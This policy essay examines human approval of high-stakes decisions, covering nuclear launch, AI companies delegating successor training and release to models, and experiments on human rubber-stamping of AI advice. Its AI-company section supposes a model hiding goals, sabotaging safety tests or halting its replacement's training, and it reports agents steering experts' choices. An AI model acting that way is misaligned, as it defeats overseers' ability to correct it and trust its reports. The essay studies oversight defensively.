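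A leader could also misread how reliable a warning is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack is one in a thousand in any year, and that a program detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm every ten years. Over 10,000 years, there would be about ten attacks and a thousand false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is only about 1%. A president who hears that the program "detects 99% of attacks" may think that chance is 99%. The chance would be higher in a severe crisis, but somebody would still have to explain the difference to the president in the few minutes available.

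Confirmation from a second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. But if one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a fault in the model could make both appear to show an attack, so the second warning would add little evidence.

The list of options can also narrow the decision. Suppose a program gives the president three possible strikes, ranks a strike on missile bases first, and leaves out the option of waiting for radar to confirm the attack. He could choose freely among the three and never consider the best course. The grant fund's director was in a similar position when she read only the applications that scored above 70. The president would officially make the decision, but the program's output could determine it, particularly since people often defer to machine advice.

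AI might also improve the decision. If it identified a launch sooner, the president would have more time to decide, and a better program might not mistake sunlight on clouds for a launch. In 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. A program that checked warnings against other data might have caught the error faster than the staff did. A ban on all AI in warning systems would give up these benefits, which is one reason to bar AI only from the decision itself.

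Much of the time pressure comes from the option of launching land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. A president willing to wait could retaliate later from submarines. Since 1998, India has proposed a General Assembly resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert, as The Tribune notes. Taking them off high alert would give leaders time to question a warning, whether it came from a person or a program. Opponents fear that it would leave missiles exposed to a surprise attack, and that countries racing to put their weapons back on alert could make a crisis worse.

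### Why some want a binding ban and others decline one

Supporters of a binding ban can point out that several nuclear powers already say they will keep the decision with people. If they mean it, a treaty would require little of them, and it would be more likely than a readout to survive a change of government. It could also reduce the fear that a rival will automate first. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act. A state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a reason to automate more of its response, and its rivals may then feel forced to do the same.

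So far, the strongest calls for human control have come from states without nuclear weapons. In December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in early-warning and command systems. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states did not attend the conference. An agreement among the parties cannot bind those states.

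The United States and Russia voted against resolution 80/23, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the broader military AI resolution risked leading to a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". That objection is weaker against a narrow rule on nuclear launch, which would leave almost all uses of AI alone. But resolution 80/23 is less narrow. It demands oversight of whole command systems and opens by describing the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. Countries that rely on these weapons are unlikely to welcome that.

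A nuclear-armed state has other reasons to hesitate. Its weapons must never fire without a valid order, but to deter an attack they must also always fire when the leader gives one. Its military may worry that a vague duty of "oversight" would forbid software that keeps communications working after an attack. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as AI, since warning systems have used computers for decades. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

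### Checking another state's software

Governments that wanted a ban would still need a way to tell whether the others were obeying it. Missiles are large enough for satellites to photograph and inspectors to count. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year, in which inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. But inspectors may not be able to tell by looking at a computer whether it only advises an officer or can send a launch order.

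If China let American inspectors read the code of its nuclear command system, they would still have to confirm that the computers were running that code. A digital fingerprint could show that two copies matched, but the inspectors would have to trust the machine that calculated it. They would also need to know that no other computer could send a launch order. If the system contained a large neural network, reading its code and its millions of numerical settings would not reliably show how it would behave in a crisis. Engineers could also install different software soon after the inspectors left.

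China would have good reason to refuse inspections of its nuclear command system, because inspectors who learned enough to verify it might also learn how to disable it or forge an order. The United States would refuse for the same reason. Secrecy protects both countries from sabotage, but it also prevents each from proving that it has kept its promise to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people.

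Physical controls are easier to check. A state could show visitors that its missiles will not launch until two people turn keys in a circuit with no network connection. This evidence would be incomplete, because the visitors would see only the sites their hosts chose, and the two people might be acting on a warning that no human had assessed. Verification is therefore most feasible at the launch step, although AI could have most of its influence earlier, around the warning stage.

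States sometimes accept bans they cannot verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. A secret automatic launch system would be less appealing in one respect, because it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it, but a government might still want one to ensure retaliation.

Governments can also exchange information without opening their systems to inspection. Resolution 80/23 asks nuclear-armed states to report voluntarily on their policies and how they carry them out. Bessent said in September that the United States had proposed an AI notification mechanism to China, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the mechanism also covered command systems, either government could report a software malfunction before the other mistook it for preparations to attack.

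## AI companies: who approves training runs and releases

At the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, existing models now do much of the work of creating new ones. These companies could soon have to decide whether to let a model approve the building of its own replacement.

A new model begins with a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust its numerical settings for weeks or months. The company then tests the model, usually lets its staff use it, and decides whether to release it to the public. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, help at every stage, while other software monitors them. A company might therefore ask a model to approve training or releasing its successor, or to approve monitoring it less.

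### Judging a successor

In recursive self-improvement, a model would build a better version of itself, which could then build a better one still. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* lists the jobs a company would have to automate before this could happen, including the work of safety teams, who check that a newly trained model will not cause harm. According to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude already does some of this work by evaluating new models and performing safety audits.

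Suppose a company uses a model called Alder to build its successor, Birch. Alder writes most of the code, filters the training data, runs the safety tests and drafts a six-page summary that recommends release. The executive who decides reads little besides the summary, so she depends heavily on Alder. But she can still refuse or ask a colleague to repeat a test, whereas if Alder also approved the release, no one else would have judged Birch.

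Training may have given Alder a goal its developers did not intend, and Alder might hide that goal or pass it on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage to include a model tampering with an organisation's decision-making in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, for example by altering the results of safety research. The report rated the risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, which the company was already using in model training and deployment safeguards. But Anthropic thought serious harm would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight, depending on their goals and on how well people monitored them.

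Letting Alder approve Birch is risky even if Alder has no hidden goals. If Alder fails to recognise a certain kind of dangerous chemistry question, it may leave such questions out of the safety tests and then approve Birch because it passed. GitHub's rule that a developer cannot approve code she asked Copilot to write is based on a similar concern. A model from another company would be a more independent reviewer, although models trained on similar data may share some blind spots.

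Human approvers have their own interests. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. A founder who delays a risky release may lose a lot of money. But the board can question or dismiss an executive, and a court can make her testify.

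### Whom the companies' frameworks name

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes standard risk management as analysing how likely and severe a harm is, then deciding whether the risk is acceptable. AI companies' published safety frameworks divide the work in roughly this way. Staff, often with help from AI, examine a model, and senior people approve what happens next.

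Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards were good enough. They had to share these decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic has rewritten the policy since then, most recently in version 3.4 of July 2026, but senior people such as the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the most important decisions.

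Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the board and its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

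Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, if a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, a corporate governance body must accept a written argument that releasing it is safe before the company does so. The February 2025 version mentions several internal councils that might review the company's plans, including one on the safety of artificial general intelligence, but does not name an officer responsible for the result.

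These frameworks assign decisions to people, or to bodies made up of people, but none of the versions described here expressly forbids an AI system from approving anything. OpenAI's comes closest because it refers to "a person", which an AI model is not, but the wording reads like an ordinary rule on delegation. The Linux project states that AI agents must not sign patches. If Alder approved a release that OpenAI's framework reserves for the chief executive, the company would break its own policy. But the frameworks leave many smaller decisions to unnamed staff, who could hand them to an agent without breaking any rule that names an officer.

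Those smaller decisions can largely determine the bigger ones. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. They propose recording a named person for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. The record would also show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand and whether anyone could still reverse it. Naming a committee would not be enough, so Google DeepMind's councils would not meet the requirement for a named person.

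Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish who can stop a training run or a release and whether anyone has tested that power. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. But if all seven founders agree, they can dissolve the trust with the support of a majority of voting shareholders. According to HeadTopics, Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could therefore ally against the trust and neutralise its control in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more safety tests.

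### Apollo Research on "handoff"

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how far these companies have delegated their own work to AI. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and has tested monitoring tools for Anthropic and OpenAI. It defines "handoff" as the gradual transfer of AI research and development to AI agents, which would be complete when agents built their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation.

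Handoff has three parts. Execution covers the work itself, such as writing code, filtering training data and scoring a model's answers during training. Review covers checking other agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work. Decision-making covers choosing what to research and authorising actions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse. The grant fund's director was authorising an action when she approved the £48,000.

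Pistillo and colleagues conclude that companies have handed over nearly all execution to AI agents and are rapidly handing over review. Companies have handed over decision-making the least, although in one Anthropic project the agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues warn that agents are increasingly taking over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The body of the report does not support the claim about deployment, since they find that people still control consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. Most of their evidence of a change concerns agents choosing experiments, which is very different from approving a public release.

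They suggest that the government draw up a list of decisions that could stay with people. Their examples are:

- approving an expensive pre-training run, the first and usually the largest stage of training
- scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside the company or releasing it outside
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- continuing development from a particular checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model in training
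- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment because of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model

The list sensibly covers internal use. A model can interfere with its successor's training before any customer has access to it, so a rule covering only public releases would apply too late. Anthropic, for example, deployed Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff before releasing it.

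Some of the reserved decisions would need a numerical threshold. If a company required human approval only for experiments costing more than $1 million, an agent could run 400 experiments at $10,000 each and spend $4 million without asking anyone. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how much computing power agents may allocate at their own discretion, which would reveal such spending. A company could also limit an agent's total spending.

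Whether people should have to approve every pause is less clear. An AI company might want to let any monitoring program stop a suspicious run but allow only a person to start or resume it, the reverse of the refusal-only bar in health insurance. Stopping quickly can matter. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to shut down the run. Automatic pauses also carry a risk, since Alder could halt the training of its intended replacement. People would need to review the pause soon afterwards and be able to resume the run.

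Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies make three disclosures about authorisation:

- whether they reserve any consequential decisions for people
- how they ensure that the people approving those decisions form their own judgment, for example by testing whether they reject proposals that contain deliberate errors
- any case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway

The companies would report this information to the authorities in confidence, publish it in their safety reports, or do both. Independent assessors would check it. Because these duties only require disclosure, a company could comply by replying that it reserves no decisions for people. Regulators and customers would at least know that. The question about judgment is meant to reveal whether people are rubber-stamping AI recommendations. In a recent trial, 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent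 had been secretly assigned to favour.

People outside the AI companies cannot currently tell which decisions the companies commit to keeping in human hands, however capable AI becomes. Pistillo and colleagues find this unclear, citing *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues from the research organisation RAND. The RAND paper treats an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. That supports stricter human approval as agents gain independence, but it does not identify the decisions that should always stay with people.

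### What Anthropic told investors

Readers can check Apollo's finding against Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes its business and risks. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

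Anthropic said in its amended S-1 that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI takes on more of its research. Pistillo and colleagues note that the company did not say which decisions. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic also promised to keep people involved in AI development even if full automation became feasible, and that it might amend its Responsible Scaling Policy to record this.

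The filing therefore supports Apollo's finding, at least for Anthropic. The promise of human involvement is broad, but it could be met by an employee who sets a research goal in January and reads the results in June. The American and Chinese understanding on military operations has the same gap. A requirement for human approval would be stronger, but Anthropic was only considering one, so its policy presumably did not already contain such a general rule.

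According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic told investors that it had used AI to develop models and had failed to recognise jumps in their capabilities until development was complete. An executive who approves a training run may therefore be approving a much more capable model than she expects. A second approval partway through, based on new tests, would reduce this risk, but the tests could miss the jump too.

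An S-1 gives such statements some legal weight because investors can sue a company that misleads them, but a stated intention to consider a rule is hard to enforce. The opinion article in The Korea Times suggests borrowing from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and requires many public companies to have an independent auditor verify them. A similar law for AI could require audits of the most important safety controls. The 2002 act also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify financial reports personally. A safety version could require a named executive to certify that people had approved every reserved decision, much as a Qualified Person certifies a batch of medicine.

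### How much AI already does

The most detailed public figures on automation come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 rated its own research and development on a scale from 0 to 5 that the research organisation Epoch AI had proposed in June. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task, and at level 5 it works fully autonomously. At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of the work under close human direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At level 4, "AI leads", agents complete most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, redirect the work when needed and approve the output.

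Anthropic rated more than 90% of its work at level 3 or above. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, so at least 64% was at level 3. In the research it measured, the company found no part where Claude worked fully autonomously.

At level 4, people by definition still approve the output, so the 26% measures how much work AI prepares for approval, not the share of decisions that Claude makes. It also doesn't measure how carefully people review that work. Claude produced the ratings and people then checked them, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. If Claude overrated its own contribution and the reviewers didn't fully correct for this, the figure would be too high.

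An average can also hide the full automation of a line of research. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. The company would report 26% whether those 26 tasks were spread evenly or included every task in two of the lines. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to publish automation levels for each type of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require companies to report automation levels.

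Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in November. These figures measure how much work agents do, but not who decides what the code should do or whether a training run should go ahead.

People read very little of what the agents produce. Pistillo and colleagues calculate the share from the companies' published figures. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 transcripts a week, or roughly one in every one to two million. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding sessions.

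Anthropic's estimate covers only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI's covers only coding agents. Both count reviews by people who look for dangerous behaviour, so they leave out engineers who read Claude's code before accepting it. A small sample can be enough if the software reliably picks out the worst cases. But Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate the human review step, so there is little public evidence that the 50 cases people review each week are the worst ones. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to read, reading 50 a week would take nearly two years, although the company could presumably assign more staff in an emergency.

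Outsiders can only partly check any of this. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the pace of Anthropic's research in the most extensive independent assessment so far. Most of the decisive evidence is redacted in the published version, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped partway through. Anthropic has since given six outside researchers the same access as employees, according to The Korea Times. They may see more, but this access does not let them stop a release.

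### Why the companies want to delegate more

Competition is the main reason the companies give for using AI to build its successors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic has also written that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead. At that point, each step that waits for a person delays the faster work around it. A company that keeps human approval may fear that a less careful rival will gain the lead first.

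Other reasons are more attractive. Nobody could hire enough people to read 100 million transcripts a week, so AI review may catch problems that would otherwise go unseen. Faster research could also bring large benefits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has suggested that AI could speed up medical research and improve cybersecurity, according to Antena 3's *Anthropic avertizează că ne apropiem rapid de un moment critic pentru omenire*.

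But Kaplan also called letting AI systems train other AI systems an extremely high-stakes decision, which he thought humanity might face between 2027 and 2030. He said nobody knows where the process will lead once people are no longer involved. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, Anthropic also warned investors in its original S-1 that AI-assisted research could make models more capable faster than the company could develop safety measures for them.

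These are good reasons for using AI to do research and to examine it, but weaker ones for letting AI approve a release or reduce its own monitoring. A company makes few decisions of that size, so keeping them for people takes much less work than having people read every line of code. The smaller decisions that come before them are more difficult, because human approval is slow and a mistake may still shape the next model.

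### A red line, an accord and a bill

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and issued a statement on red lines for AI. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award in computing. They wrote that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and they included building new systems of similar or greater ability in this restriction.

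The Beijing statement comes closer to a bar on AI approval than the company frameworks do. Under it, an AI system could not build its successor without a person's explicit approval and human assistance. Read literally, it also covers any system that is able to improve itself alone, even if nobody has let it try. But the statement came from scientists who had no power to bind companies or governments, and it does not specify how much a person must understand before approving, so approval without any real review might satisfy its wording.

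On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which deals with how companies govern themselves. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help detect a company that let AI approve its own successor, but only if the company had first promised not to.

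Congress is considering a bill with more force, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with five cosponsors. It would require developers to have safety frameworks and would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. Pistillo and colleagues include both the accord and the bill among measures that largely do not require companies to disclose specific information about handoff. The emergency powers would let someone outside the company intervene, but they would not require a person to approve a training run before it starts. The Secretary would also need to learn of the danger in time, and companies now largely decide what to disclose.

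## Does a human approver still decide? The evidence

A bar on AI approval protects people only if human approvers sometimes overrule the program, and do so when its advice is wrong. Researchers have studied how analysts, recruiters, bankers and doctors respond to AI advice, mostly in experiments where no real jobs or loans were at stake.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

The 86% figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the common assumption that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the important decisions herself, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

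Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes a study of 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and eleven chose to work without an agent. Each analyst evaluated a fictional programme that advised farms, and recommended expanding or ending it. The analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible answers: how to measure productivity, which method of comparison to use, how to weight the data, and whether to estimate the effect for every farm in the cooperative or only for those that had joined the programme.

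A coin flip decided which answer each analyst's agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for that answer without distorting the data, and change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the rate would have been about 50%, because the coin would have matched the analysts' own preference half the time. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity.

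The agent also changed analysts' minds. Mediafax reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% recommended doing so, compared with 36% of the others. With so few participants, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.069, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The trial also found no clear evidence that the agent led analysts to make recommendations that contradicted their own results. By that stage, they had a numerical estimate of the programme's benefit and a threshold to compare it with.

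But the four earlier decisions had helped produce that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agents' assigned preferences on those four decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The grant fund's director could have the same problem. She might reject a program's advice to refuse the allotment society without noticing that the program had chosen how to count the remaining years of the lease, and a bar on AI approval would not cover that choice.

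Most analysts did not seem to realise how much the agent had influenced them. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% of those who answered the closing questionnaire felt that the recommendation belonged more to them than to the agent. But in explaining their choices, 77% of the analysts used at least one argument that the agent had given them, sometimes in nearly the same words, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. An auditor reading those explanations would usually have concluded that the analyst had worked out the reasons alone.

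The trial has important limits. The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences, so agents may have less influence in everyday use. Because both answers to each question were defensible, following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial cannot show whether the analysts would have accepted bad advice. The analysts may also have cared less about a fictional programme than about a real one.

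Working with the agent may also have had benefits. The analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who worked alone. Of the 50 who used it, 3 made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked alone. But the analysts chose which group to join, and those who worked alone had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused these differences.

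### Recommendations that discriminate

An approver who follows defensible advice does little harm. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested what professionals do when the advice is unfair. In its experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

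Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. The professionals therefore did not prevent the discriminatory system from affecting the outcome. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but not nationality bias.

An agreement rate of 55% is much lower than 86%, but the professionals were not using their independence to correct the program. If they were choosing between two applicants, a coin toss would have matched the program's choice half the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) emphasised instead that they were equally likely to follow fair and unfair systems. Both descriptions fit people who mostly followed their own preferences. Such reviewers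 are not rubber-stamping, but their independence does not help an applicant if they share the program's prejudice.

The European Commission reported that, in interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. It concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. More time or better concentration would not have solved this problem, because a loan officer who believes her job is to protect the bank's money will use a careful review to do that.

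Researchers at the University of Washington found that people imitated AI recommendations much more. They asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, and details such as names and student societies indicated their race. Participants chose once without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The researchers simulated the AI system so they could control its bias. People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates without advice or with neutral advice, but when the advice was biased, their choices became biased in the same direction.

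The candidates' equal qualifications may explain part of the difference from the European experiment, because people had little reason besides the recommendation to prefer one candidate over another. An approver is probably easiest to influence in close cases like these, which are often reserved for people.

### Earlier reviews and what newer work changes

Doubts about human oversight predate AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, since officials can point to the person in charge. He wanted agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it. Commenting on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommended using human monitors only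 where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The final Act does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

The broadest numerical evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better.

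A human approver is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy when a program is right more often than she is, because many of her changes will be mistakes. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool read X-rays better than two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their average performance, partly because they often overrode its high-confidence predictions.

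The experiments in the 2024 review date from before mid-2023. Most asked people to accept or reject a prediction on a question with a right answer. The agent in Anthropic's trial did the analysis itself and argued for its choices, on questions with no single right answer. The radiologists trusted a good tool too little, while the analysts accepted nearly everything. People may find it harder to reject a recommendation that an agent explains in fluent prose than a percentage on a screen, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

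People may also defer more as AI systems improve. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that, in simulated tasks involving grammar, travel and questions about images, participants let the AI decide more often when they believed it was more accurate. This is sensible if they are right about its accuracy. However, knowing more about AI made no reliable difference to how much people delegated, so general training about AI may not make approvers more selective.

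### Poland's job centres and the override rate

An experiment lasts an hour or two, but an official may work with the same program for years. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the program scored each piece of data from 0 to 8. The Berlin internet research institute HIIG reports that 65% of people were in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III had less chance of getting help.

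Officials could change the result, but reportedly did so in only about 0.6% of cases. That figure alone cannot prove that a human check on an algorithm is a formality, though critics have often cited it as proof.

If reviewers never change a correct result, the override rate is the program's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. If the Polish program was wrong in 0.6% of cases and officials corrected every mistake, they would have changed 0.6% of the results. They would also have changed 0.6% if the program was wrong in 15% of cases and they caught one mistake in 25. A low override rate is therefore equally consistent with an accurate system and an inattentive reviewer. A high rate isn't good evidence of sound judgment either, since the radiologists overrode predictions they should have trusted.

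In the Polish government's own evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Officials who thought so poorly of the program are unlikely to have left its results unchanged because they found them accurate. They may have lacked time, or worried about having to justify a change to a superior.

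But officials could also influence a profile before the program calculated it. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers, and the official had to fit a person's story into one of them. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, which examines profiling from front-line staff's point of view, shows that such interpretation was part of the process. An official who wanted a single mother to get training could perhaps record "lack of skills" instead of "caring for children". That would affect the decision without an override, so it would not be counted in the 0.6%.

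Review times have a similar weakness. The 1.2-second average reported for Cigna is too short for careful reading, but a ten-minute average would not show what the doctor did in that time.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

An organisation needs cases where it already knows the right answer to separate the program's accuracy from the reviewer's attention. One way to get them is a seeded-error test, in which the organisation plants flawed proposals among a reviewer's ordinary work and counts how many she rejects.

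American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' X-ray images to measure how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those from real patients, without knowing the results the tester expects, and may face sanctions if they do badly.

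Someone also has to use the test results. In a 2016 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the Transportation Security Administration to make its screening data complete and use it fully.

In a similar test, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

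AI companies have begun to test their monitoring software with planted failures. Apollo Research inserted failures of varying severity into records of real agents' work to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools would miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those tools flag, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

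Suppose an AI company plants 40 flawed proposals among the decisions that one executive approves over a year. Some would weaken the monitoring of agents for no good reason, and others would rely on a safety test that nobody had run. She catches 12, or 30%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 18% to 45%. The company can be fairly sure that she misses more than half of such flaws, but it cannot conclude that she is worse than a colleague who catches 16. If she caught 120 out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 35%, but planting 400 flaws would waste a lot of her time.

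The detection rate also helps the company interpret the override rate. If the executive rejects 0.6% of real proposals and catches 30% of flaws, then about 2% of real proposals are flawed, and she approves most of those. This estimate assumes that the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as real ones and that she rarely rejects a sound proposal. The company should therefore also record how often she rejects sound proposals, since rejecting every proposal would catch all 40 planted flaws.

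The company also has to stop a planted proposal from taking effect if the executive approves it. This is easy at an airport, where the planted weapon is only an image on the screen. It takes more care when the proposal would start a training run or switch off a safeguard. Someone other than the executive has to know which proposals are false.

Reviewers who suspect a test usually pay more attention, so Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work. An executive who hears that the annual test is in March may read every proposal that month. Spreading the flaws over the year reduces this problem. Some organisations might not mind reviewers' suspicion, because a reviewer who thinks any proposal could be a test has a reason to read them all.

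A seeded-error test does not suit decisions with two defensible answers, because neither answer is an error. For these, an organisation could borrow the coin flip from Anthropic's trial. It could use closed cases, so that the test affects no pending application, and have an agent argue for approval to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and for refusal to the other half. If 80% of the first group approve and 30% of the second do, the agent's recommendation is strongly influencing their decisions.

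### Which remedies for rubber-stamping have evidence behind them

Making reviewers decide before they see the advice is the remedy with the most direct support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to choose first, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. All three designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than showing it with an explanation did. People still accepted some wrong advice, and they liked these designs less.

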